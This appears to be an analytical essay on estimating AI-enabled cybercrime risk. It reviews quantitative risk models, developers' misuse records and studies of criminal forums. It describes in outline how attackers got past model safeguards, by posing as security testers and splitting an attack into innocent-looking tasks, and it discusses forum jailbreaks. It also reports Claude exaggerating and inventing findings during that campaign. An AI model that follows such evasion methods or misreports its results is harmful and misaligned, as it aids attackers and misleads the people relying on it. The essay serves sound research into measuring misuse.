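Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, criticize researchers who treat a model's success on hacking tests as evidence of risk. Such tests measure capability, but risk also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool and how much harm they do with it. The two wrote 100 realistic, neutrally worded technical questions that an attacker might ask and put them to three models from 2024 or earlier. The models answered at least 90 percent of the questions and got between 33 and 55 percent right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda nevertheless rated the risk as moderate, because the answers only sped up known techniques and were of little use to people without technical knowledge.

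Their example of a capability that may add little harm is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write good phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in the year after ChatGPT came out. One industry group saw a sudden fall in phishing when a free service for registering web addresses closed. Criminals were probably not limited by their ability to write the emails, so a model that wrote them well would have had a small *u*.

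Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the counterargument that broad testing is a useful early warning because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. This argument looks stronger now than it did in 2025, given the one-person hacking campaigns in Anthropic's 2026 report. An estimate of adoption or uplift can go out of date within a year.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They multiplied these to get the expected yearly harm, first without AI and then with it. Seven of the nine models showed more expected harm with the best AI of late 2025. The increase came mainly from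 additional attackers in some scenarios and from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

These figures assume that every attacker in a scenario uses AI and that no safeguard hinders them, so *p* is 1 and *r* is 0. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because attackers could still get around those on the leading AI models, and they suggest adding a term for access as safeguards improve. Without that term, their models can estimate how much harm AI might add but not how much of it a restriction would prevent.

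*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to estimate that missing term. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. The paper's example covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, the damage per success, how long novices will persist, and how their chance of success grows with time. Hired testers then measure how long it takes to get harmful answers past the safeguards, and the developer adds that time to the time an attacker needs. For example, if a novice will spend ten weeks on an attempt and getting past the safeguards takes four of them, the novice is as likely to succeed as someone who worked for six weeks with an unguarded model.

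This improves on counting blocked requests because it links a safeguard's strength to the harm it prevents. But the model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, whether or not the AI is available, so it misses latent demand unless the experts add it by hand. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn that developers who deal with the uncertainty by always assuming the worst may raise false alarms.

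The largest published total is in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and the paper's central estimate is that public access to a model this capable would add $67.9 billion a year. About 73 percent of that increase comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, rather than the elite break-ins that most worry developers. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5 percent of what the public version gives them, which means an *r* of about 98.5 percent in the notation above.

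The $1 billion benchmark, adapted from a California law's definition of a catastrophic incident, is a ceiling on harm, not a break-even point. A restriction that prevented only half of the $67.9 billion in harm would leave about $34 billion, far above the ceiling, but would still be worth imposing at any plausible cost. A restriction can also prevent more harm than it causes when a model is already below the ceiling. Ceilings are easier to audit, but they ignore what legitimate users lose. The calculations by Murray and colleagues and by Clymer and colleagues also ignore that loss, and of these analyses only Commey's counts it.

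### Can guessed inputs justify anything?

Most of the numbers in these models are guesses, so a developer that wanted a restriction could choose ones that support it. A large enough *H*, for example, would justify blocking almost anything. Someone who opposed the restriction could just as easily enter an uplift of zero.

The published models give this objection some support. Murray and colleagues asked nine human experts, and a language model playing the part of experts, to estimate the inputs for one type of ransomware attack. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were higher than the model's, in places by more than a factor of ten. For the other eight attacks, only the language model estimated uplift. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions. Commey compared four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, over thousands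 of combinations of thirteen inputs. Each policy was best for some combinations, and how often depended strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

Security regulators have the same difficulty. The Center for Progressive Reform's *National Security Spending Doesn't Have to Clear Cost-Benefit Test* reports that the White House budget office under President Obama left almost all homeland security rules out of its yearly totals of regulatory benefits because those benefits depend on guesses about hypothetical attacks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes existing estimates of the likelihood of biological incidents as heavily contested.

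Using ranges instead of single numbers is a partial reply. In the fraud example, suppose *u* could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1, *r* from 0.25 to 0.75, and *H* from $5,000 to $20,000. The break-even number then runs from about 33,000 attackers, with all three at their highest, to 4 million, with all three at their lowest. Even with such a wide range, the restriction is not worthwhile under any combination if there are 10,000 attackers, and is worthwhile under every combination if there are 5 million. Someone can change the answer by picking convenient inputs only if the number of attackers is between the two limits.

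All three inputs are unlikely to be at an extreme together. Analysts can account for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer thousands of times draws a random value for each input from its range and calculates the result. The output shows how often the restriction would be worthwhile. A **sensitivity analysis** varies the inputs to find which of them affect the answer most. Anterola and colleagues, for example, note that the cost of cybercrime without AI could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the low end, their estimate for public access would be about $14 billion, far above their benchmark. Their conclusion about access for vetted users is less certain because it changes within the range. But both results also depend on their own guesses about how much AI adds.

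Ranges don't help if the analyst sets them badly. Farber, replying to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's case for break-even analysis, points out that agencies use the method when they know too little to make a single estimate, so they may also know too little to set upper and lower limits. He worries most that they will leave unlikely disasters out of the range, as when officials failed to consider that terrorists might use airliners as weapons. In the catastrophe example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its model gives no uplift and a 10 percent chance that *u* is 0.001. If it uses the most likely value, zero, no number of attackers could justify the restriction. If it uses the average, 0.0001, ten attackers are enough. The average is the right value because the small chance of a real uplift accounts for all of the expected harm.

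Multiplying averages can also go wrong when the terms are correlated. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticized a similar formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protecting against terrorism. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 attackers are opportunists who do $1,000 of damage each, and that a restriction stops 90 percent of them. The other 100 are professionals who do $100,000 each, and the restriction stops only 10 percent of them. On average, the restriction stops 82 percent of attackers and an attacker does $10,900 of damage, so multiplying the averages suggests a saving of $8,938 per attacker. The true figure is $1,810, because the restriction mostly stops the attackers who do the least damage. Analysts can avoid this error by calculating the benefit for each group separately and adding the results.

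With these precautions, the objection is much weaker for common harms, where a developer can check several of the inputs against data. It remains strong for catastrophes. If experts' estimates of *u* differ by a factor of 10,000, the formula cannot show who is right, but the experts can still use it to see that they disagree about uplift and avoid arguing over the number of banned accounts.

### Which measurements are worth paying for

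When the decision to restrict a model depends on an uncertain input, a developer can measure that input before deciding. The **value of information** is the amount by which learning something is expected to improve a decision. It is zero if no possible finding would change what the developer does.

In the fraud example, suppose the developer thinks that 100,000 and 400,000 attackers are equally likely. At $50 of benefit per attacker, the restriction would lose $5 million a year in the first case and gain $10 million in the second. Without more evidence, the developer should restrict, for an average gain of $2.5 million. If it could learn the true number first, it would restrict only in the second case, for an average gain of $5 million. A perfect count is therefore worth up to $2.5 million a year, and an imperfect one less.

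In the catastrophe example, suppose the developer is confident there are between 5 and 50 attackers. The restriction would save between $50 million and $500 million a year for $10 million, so a better count wouldn't change the decision and is worth nothing. But suppose there are 10 attackers and the uplift is equally likely to be 0.001 or zero. The restriction then either gains $90 million a year or loses $10 million, for an average gain of $40 million. A developer that knew the uplift would avoid the loss and gain $45 million on average, so learning the uplift is worth up to $5 million a year. The developer should therefore spend its research budget on experiments that compare people's success with and without the model.

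Murray and colleagues note that such experiments are costly, that some are practically impossible (nobody can run a realistic trial with state spies), and that they measure only today's models. Data on the number of attackers is also scarce, because criminals don't publish their plans and companies often hide break-ins to protect their reputations. In the nine cyber models, all four terms contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so even a perfect count of attackers would leave much of that uncertainty.

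## What developers' records of misuse show

AI developers can count some attackers directly, because they keep records of what people ask their models to do. Each developer can count only the attackers it recognized among its own users, but its records contain details that nobody outside the company can see.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. From all the accounts banned for such activity, the researchers chose these because their records were detailed enough to classify what each user did. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations of 482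 techniques.

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Malware was the subject for 560 of the 832 accounts (67 percent), and 65 percent wanted to hide malicious code or files from security software. Another group of 54 accounts (6.5 percent) used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network already broken into. A block on malware would therefore have affected about ten times as many of these accounts as a block on lateral movement. But the 54 seem to have been more dangerous than average, with a mean risk score of 56 out of 100, compared with 47 for the whole sample.

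These percentages may not hold for everyone Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. Users who did more left more detail, so the sample probably contains too many highly active attackers and too few people who asked once and gave up. The study also does not include the total number of users, so readers cannot use it to calculate how common cyber misuse is on Claude.

Anthropic designed its own risk score, which gives an account up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for the model's capacity to enable the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences. It adds the three, whereas the risk models in the previous section multiply their terms. An account with full marks for the attacker and the model but none for consequences would score 70 by adding and zero by multiplying.

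Guru and colleagues chose to add the factors rather than multiply them because multiplying could give a score of zero to someone who has built working malware but has no known victim yet, a case that investigators should look at now. Adding therefore makes sense for a score used to decide whom to investigate first. But the researchers acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a developer can't use it to estimate expected harm or assume that an account scoring 60 is twice as dangerous as one scoring 30.

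The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the last six. If each half contained about 416 accounts, chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. The attackers may have changed, since Guru and colleagues saw more users, including some with little skill, ask for help inside live networks. But the median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the use of individual techniques changed only modestly. For example, attempts to find out which user accounts exist on a breached system rose by about 9 percent, and the development of attack tools fell by 12 percent.

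The researchers also accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. In principle, it could explain all of it. For example, there might be 1,000 low-risk attackers and 1,000 higher-risk ones in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 200 of the low-risk group and 100 of the higher-risk group, so 33 percent of the accounts it bans are higher-risk. Its detectors then improve, and in the second half it catches 200 and 250, so the higher-risk share rises to 56 percent even though the attackers haven't changed. The actual rise probably came from both better detection and a real change in attackers, but the study can't show how much came from each. Anthropic has since extended its detectors to techniques associated with high scores, so a repeat of the study could find a further rise even if attackers behave as before.

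### Case reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Companies' publications about misuse are mostly case studies, selected because they are interesting. Anthropic's September 2026 report has about forty pages on influence operations and four on scams and fraud, though fraud is probably much more common. Cases selected this way can't show how common misuse is, but a single case can be evidence about uplift, or about whether a restriction made an attacker give up.

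OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports an unusually direct observation of displacement. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort appeared to involve hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local computers. The refusal seems to have prevented very little in this case. OpenAI found this out only because the user came back, and it could not tell whether the refusal had made the campaign less effective.

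Other cases in the same report suggest that AI-written text was often not what limited the attackers. One Russian-linked operation generated social media posts in batches. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks this was mainly because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian campaign that set up a fake research center in Latin America. Much of its published material appeared to be original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for.

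Translation may be an exception. OpenAI banned the accounts of a fake dating agency, very likely based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. A model could provide considerable uplift if it lets a gang defraud people whose language its bosses don't speak. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and scammers may exaggerate their results to their managers.

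Each company also sees only part of an operation. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a likely Russian group used ChatGPT to write prompts that it apparently meant to give to another company's video model. Google has a wider view than most because it also investigates break-ins for clients. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines findings from that work with data from Google's Gemini models. In May 2026, Google announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's makers. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented that. A developer that watched only its own chatbot might have missed this case, though a single case doesn't show how often such attacks occur.

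Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They also built software that split the attack into tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators had to check Claude's results because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as login details that did not work.

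Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. If that means three to five, the group got into 10 to 17 percent of its targets. This is one of the few success rates that can be calculated from developers' records. Neither this rate nor the share of the work that Claude did measures uplift, because a state agency with skilled hackers might have broken into the same organizations without Claude, with more labor. If so, Claude's main benefit was probably that the same staff could attack more targets.

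### Counts of banned accounts

Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and two 2026 editions of the same page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Rules that Anthropic named as grounds |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | Usage policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Usage policy |
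| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported regions |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported regions |

The total fell by more than a third, then doubled, then rose almost eightfold, but the number of attackers probably did not change in the same way. Anthropic also listed broader grounds for bans over time, so the later totals may include kinds of bans that the earlier ones left out. Operators with many accounts, like the proxy networks, also inflate such totals. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single attempt to distill its models. The newspaper calls them 15,000 users, although far fewer people may have controlled them. Distillation also mainly threatens the developer's business, so these accounts are weak evidence that anyone else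 needs protection.

The accuracy of the bans may have changed too. Anthropic overturned about 4 percent of the bans that users appealed in late 2024 and 11 percent in early 2026. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient.

Anthropic banned at least 1.45 million accounts during the year the cyber study covered, so the study's 832 accounts were at most about one in 1,700 of those banned. The other bans could include many more cyberattackers or hardly any, because the totals don't separate cyber misuse from other violations.

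Anthropic does publish a separate count for child sexual abuse. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it sent 15,079 reports of such abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organization, in the first half of 2026. About 84 percent involved files that matched the digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Matching files doesn't require guessing the user's intent, so this count is probably more reliable than the number of bans. However, it mostly measures what people uploaded and provides little evidence of what help they wanted from Claude.

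### Refused requests

Before the US presidential election of November 2024, ChatGPT refused to generate images of the candidates. OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the election. Desmarais (2024), reporting for Euronews, described these as requests for "deepfakes", meaning realistic fake images.

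But OpenAI's rule covered images of any real person, whatever the purpose. The count would have included someone who wanted a cartoon of Trump for a birthday card, or a teacher preparing a lesson on the election. It therefore measures how often people requested images the rule prohibited, not how often they meant to deceive voters.

OpenAI's figure of 250,000 counts blocked requests, not people, and many people try again after a refusal. If each person tried five times, the requests came from 50,000 people. If one in 100 of those people meant to deceive voters, there were 500 attackers, but if one in 10,000 did, there were five. The figure is compatible with either number. Like any log of blocked requests, it also leaves out attackers who used other tools instead.

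OpenAI also looked for covert influence operations and saw no evidence that any operation targeting the US election had gone viral or built a lasting audience through its models. This finding is closer to a measure of harm than the refused requests are, but because of the masking effect, it cannot show that few attackers tried. OpenAI could have learned more about demand by checking the conversations around a random sample of refused requests for signs of intent.

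### Which figures have a denominator

A misuse rate is the number of cases divided by the number of users, accounts or requests among which they occurred. Several published figures allow this calculation, but none of the rates below covers all users.

| Source | Count | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement | 832 selected accounts | 6.5 percent |
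| Anthropic, bans in early 2026 | 42,000 overturned bans | 398,000 appeals | 11 percent |
| Anthropic, espionage case | A handful of break-ins | About 30 targets | 10 to 17 percent |
| OpenAI, 2024 election | More than 250,000 refused requests | None | None |

OpenAI has published one comparison between harmful and harmless use. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, the company found that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, and that it handles millions of scam-detection interactions a month. If "millions" means at least 2 million, then at least about 670,000 interactions a month help run scams. That would mean about 6,700 scammers if each has 100 such interactions a month, or about 67,000 if each has ten. In the previous section's invented fraud example, the restriction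 broke even at 40,000 attackers using the model, which is between these two estimates.

A developer could estimate the rate of misuse more accurately by sampling conversations from all its users. To protect privacy, a model could read the sample, assign each conversation to a category and give staff only the totals. If one conversation in 10,000 involved misuse, a random sample of a million would contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent. But false positives could far outnumber the real cases. Someone would then have to read at least some of the flagged conversations to correct the total, which would reduce users' privacy.

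### Do companies overstate or understate misuse?

Outsiders can rarely check any of these figures, and the companies that publish them have a stake in what readers conclude. After the espionage report, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The Stack, a technology news site, collected this and other criticisms, including complaints from several security specialists that Anthropic had left out the technical traces, such as web addresses and file fingerprints, that other organizations could use to check their own networks. One wrote that "not a whole lot of the information is verifiable". Another asked why Chinese attackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI.

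Some of these objections have good answers. LeCun had his own interest, since Meta was then releasing open-weight models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two other groups, both likely from China, that used ChatGPT although Chinese models were available. OpenAI could not determine why, but these cases make it less surprising that the group in Anthropic's account used an American model. The Stack also notes that the security firm Volexity had separately concluded, with high confidence, that another hacking group was using language models, and had published technical traces. A company that only wanted to advertise its model would be unlikely to report that Claude invented findings and was deceived by a cover story.

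The complaint about missing evidence is harder to dismiss. MITRE ATT&CK's public catalog includes the case as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, but the entry follows Anthropic's account, so it adds little independent confirmation. Anthropic has since become somewhat more open. The 832-account study describes which techniques the group used, and the company shares technical traces with partners in government and industry. According to WDBO, an American radio station, Anthropic's September 2026 report included pieces of malicious code and prompts. Critics still called that report unverifiable, including an X user quoted by The National (2026). Published excerpts can support an individual case, but readers cannot use them to check how many similar cases Anthropic found or left out.

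Developers also have reasons to understate misuse. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, an article by Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, points out that distrust keeps many companies from adopting AI. The threat reports are partly marketing to these companies, because they show a developer detecting an attack, stopping it and improving its safeguards. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to leave out attacks it noticed too late or could not stop, and it cannot describe the ones it never noticed. Forrester still thinks security teams would be foolish to dismiss the reports, since only the AI providers can see this activity.

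The two incentives don't cancel out, because a company can exaggerate how dangerous its attackers are while understating how many it misses. For example, OpenAI reported in 2026 that one of the two Chinese groups spread claims that AI data centers were raising electricity prices, and that the other was connected to accounts falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI has an interest in linking criticism of data centers to a foreign government. But it also reported that most of the posts got little or no engagement, and it put the operation in the lowest category of a scale for influence campaigns. That finding is more credible than OpenAI's warnings about what such groups might do next, because it makes the threat look smaller.

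Outside auditors could check much of this without publishing details that would help attackers. They would need to review a random sample of banned accounts to estimate how many harmless users the developer had removed, and a random sample of active accounts to estimate how many recognizable attackers it had missed.

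## What studies of criminal forums and markets show

Outside researchers can study attackers without a developer's permission by reading the forums where many criminals talk to one another. These forums also include people no single developer can see, such as those who run a model on their own computer or who tried AI and gave up. But researchers see only what people choose to post, and someone who asks for an AI hacking tool may never attack anybody.

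### How much criminals talk about AI

The largest study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, uses CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the collection for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it). They found 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 10, 2025. The search terms also included common words such as "model" and "prompt", so the total doesn't measure how many criminals discussed AI.

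The researchers analyzed 3,203 of these threads closely. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the range of topics. They used a language model to find the remaining 2,603, which seemed to be about AI-assisted coding or hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The selection method greatly affected the findings. The threads that the language model picked were longer and more detailed, but Hughes and colleagues concluded that on their own they would have been "wholly misleading", because nearly all of them were about coding. The other samples showed that different uses of AI were far more common. A security company that searches forums for alarming uses of AI and reports what it finds could easily be misled in the same way.

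Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied which criminals talk about AI on Dread, a discussion site on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities between February 2018 and January 2026, grouped the communities by the stage of fraud they deal with, and searched for 32 AI-related expressions.

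| Subject of the communities | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Fake identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out bank fraud | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |
| **Total** | **373,024** | **1,102** | **0.30%** |

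According to the paper's abstract, AI "saturates" the communities where people share knowledge. That is an exaggeration, since even in the hacking community only about one post or comment in a hundred mentions AI. But AI does come up less often in the two communities where people discuss carrying out fraud and laundering the proceeds. Those two had eight mentions of AI, and would have had about 25 if they had mentioned it as often as the communities for card data, fraud methods and fake documents.

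Even so, people may use AI more than they mention it. A fraudster asking for advice about a frozen bank account has no reason to add that ChatGPT wrote his emails. Sundriyal and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether AI has little to offer at these stages, has not reached them yet, or is in use by people who prefer not to discuss it. In addition, just 8.8 percent of the accounts on Dread wrote 48.4 percent of the posts and comments.

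A smaller study included some more exclusive forums, which admit people only by invitation or after vetting. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, read 163 threads from 21 forums, dated January to July 2025. The data came from Flare, a security company where Paquette works. The researchers selected the threads from 12,707 returned by Flare's search tool, excluding topics such as sexual images and automated cryptocurrency trading. They concluded that criminals were still at a stage of "experimental curiosity" about AI.

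### What criminals use AI for

Hughes and colleagues found that forum users had a lot of interest in AI but got little benefit from it for hacking itself. Many asked for free access to products such as WormGPT, which sellers advertise as chatbots without limits. The researchers found no significant evidence that these products had helped novices make working tools. People who said they had developed one such product admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products in 50 threads, but 21 came up only once or twice, and experienced users dismissed several as scams. According to the security firm ReliaQuest, building an AI attack tool is expensive and the results are unreliable, so much of the underground market sells access to existing AI instead.

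Novices also had a good alternative in the ready-made scripts that criminals have long sold or given away, and that most cybercrime runs on. These scripts probably work, whereas a beginner who asks a chatbot for malware has to know enough to find the mistakes in it. A model that writes mediocre malware therefore adds very little to what novices can already do. Skilled programmers got more out of AI, mostly by using it in place of web searches and reference sheets. Hughes and colleagues also point out that many beginners come to the forums for company and status, which they do not want from a chatbot.

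AI made more difference to spam, social media bots and romance fraud, which criminals had already automated heavily because each message or victim earns them little money. They use language models to fill websites with text that attracts search traffic and advertising revenue, and to make bots behave less predictably so that platforms don't detect them. One user who sold sexual content under a false identity described answering messages in a cloned voice and holding live video calls with a faked face when a customer wanted proof.

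These schemes did not always pay well. Forum users complained that victims had become more suspicious and that some lonely people now talked to chatbots instead of scammers. Hughes and colleagues found little first-hand discussion of faked voices or video in fraud against companies, and suspect that more professional groups do this elsewhere. Dupont also expects fraud to benefit from AI sooner than malware does. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, he said that fraud's profits are easier to reach and individuals have less protection than organizations.

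In these findings, the help that criminals value most is fluent text, believable pictures and ordinary code. This help is hard for a developer to restrict because legitimate users request the same things all the time. A block on malware is easier to design, but these findings suggest that novices were getting little use from help with malware anyway.

### Do safeguards explain the low use?

Novices may get little from AI partly because safeguards stop them. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users had some early success with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to models they could run offline, where a jailbreak keeps working, but these models were slower and much less capable. In threads from 2026, jailbreaks for commercial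 models were more elaborate.

A safeguard that people can break may still prevent a lot of crime. Someone who runs a spam business needs usable output from a model thousands of times, day after day, and the business is hard to run if the jailbreak stops working every week. This reasoning applies much less to an attacker who needs only one answer.

Fear of being watched may also deter some people. In the threads that Dupont and colleagues read, experienced users agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating with the police. One advised others to treat every new chat as though they were sitting in an investigator's office. But users also told each other to leave out identifying details and disguise what they wanted, so this fear also makes some attackers harder for developers to detect.

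The evidence that safeguards work is credible partly because Hughes and colleagues are very critical of the AI industry and did not seem to expect to find it. But it comes from complaints on forums, and nobody compared similar criminals with and without safeguards. People who gave up at once may never have posted, and people with a working jailbreak have good reason to keep it secret. The University of Edinburgh's public summary of the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, states that safeguards on the major chatbots are having "significant effects in reducing harm". The study did not measure harm, so it supports the view that safeguards help but does not show how much.

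If safeguards do deter novices, the masking effect applies to these studies too. Criminals might be getting little out of AI because of the safeguards, so a developer that removed its safeguards in response to these findings could make AI more useful to criminals.

Some novices used models without safeguards, and most of them still failed to make anything useful. But those models were weaker than the leading commercial ones, so the failures show only that weak models without safeguards gave novices little uplift. We don't know whether novices would succeed with a strong model that had no safeguards.

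Fake sexual images offer a partial test of whether easier access to AI tools increases misuse. In 2023, a forum user was selling fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each, which suggests that most customers could not easily make them. In early 2026, the image generator Grok, available on the social network X, let ordinary users create sexualized pictures of real people with very few restrictions. So many people did it that there were calls to ban X. Much of this demand probably already existed but was held back by the cost or effort of getting the pictures any other way.

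Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of such services to see how well safeguards work. This is a good idea because a stronger safeguard should make the service harder to provide, and so more expensive. But prices also rise when demand grows, so researchers would also need to know how many pictures were sold.

### Why downloads do not count attackers

Developers cannot monitor open-weight models after people download them, and the number of downloads is an imperfect measure of misuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best figures on open-weight models without effective safeguards. The study identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, by tracing the models and training data each one came from. In tests on a sample, these "uncensored" models answered 69 percent of harmful requests, compared with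 23 percent for models with safeguards.

The uncensored models had an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Attackers would account for about 18,000 of those downloads if they made one in every 10,000, but only about 18 if they made one in every 10 million. The download figures don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

There are several reasons to expect a low share. The most popular model on the list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has almost 20 million downloads. It is a general-purpose model that many developers build on, and it counts as uncensored because it has no built-in moderation. About three quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies of other models, so someone who tries several versions adds several downloads. The descriptions of 3,446 models mentioned sexual role-play, compared with 413 that mentioned offensive cybersecurity. However, download counts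 can also understate misuse, because a criminal who downloads a model once can sell access to hundreds of customers.

Lin and colleagues also searched three criminal forums. Among 16,106 listings, they found 32 that involved uncensored models, 20 of which promoted applications built on them. The search would have missed sellers who hid which model they used. Still, 32 listings are weak support for the paper's claim that these findings show "widespread abuse", at least for hacking and fraud.

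The download figures are more useful as evidence of displacement, because they show that an attacker refused by a commercial model can easily get an open-weight model that will not refuse. Restricting the commercial model therefore prevents only the harm that depends on its being better than the open-weight one. Forum users thought commercial models were much better in 2025, but the gap will shrink if open-weight models improve faster.

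### Who and what the forums leave out

Hughes and colleagues studied only forums that anyone can join, where state hackers do not ask for advice and organized criminal groups have little reason to. They argue that they would still have noticed a major advance, because criminals who find something that works usually start selling it, or guides to it, to everyone else.

This argument is good for tools that keep working after other people have bought them, but weaker for a trick that stops working once everyone copies it. One forum user, for example, wrote that the few people who succeed with fake online models would not want any attention. Some of the selling may also have moved elsewhere. *TeleHunt* (2026) identified 3,471 cybercriminal communities on the messaging service Telegram, where groups form and disappear quickly and some admit only vetted members.

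The amount of discussion about a tool is also a poor guide to its success. Threads about using AI to write articles for websites peaked early and then declined. Hughes and colleagues think this was because the method worked and people no longer needed to ask about it. Threads about WormGPT and its imitators also declined, but the researchers found mostly disappointment in those. The number of threads would follow much the same pattern in both cases, so distinguishing success from disappointment requires reading them.

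Sellers on the forums exaggerate what their products can do, and users boast. Dupont and colleagues warn that an unknown number of the posts they analyzed may come from undercover security analysts, who have to post regularly to keep their cover. They also suggest that police could flood the forums with fake AI products and plant stories about criminals whom AI tools exposed. This might slow the spread of AI among criminals, but it would make the forums less reliable as evidence of misuse.

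### Why the forums look calmer than the companies' records

Anthropic has documented a spying campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work, and individuals who each attacked several organizations. Hughes and colleagues summarize their advice to industry and governments as "don't panic". The two kinds of evidence could differ because they cover different people or periods, or because they reflect their publishers' interests.

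Differences in who was studied explain the most extreme cases. A Chinese state-sponsored group would not appear in a study of public forums, however much it used AI. But these differences do not explain everything, because many of the people Anthropic banned for cyber misuse wanted help with malware and seem to be the sort who post on forums. Dupont and colleagues included forums for more skilled criminals and still found a lot of skepticism about AI.

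For these ordinary attackers, developers' records and criminal forums may be measuring different things. If someone asks Claude for malware, gets code that does not work, and complains about it on a forum, Anthropic would be right to count the request as misuse, and a researcher reading the forum would be right to count the complaint as evidence that AI is not much use to criminals. Developers' records are better evidence of how many attackers seek help, while forums better show whether those attackers were satisfied with it.

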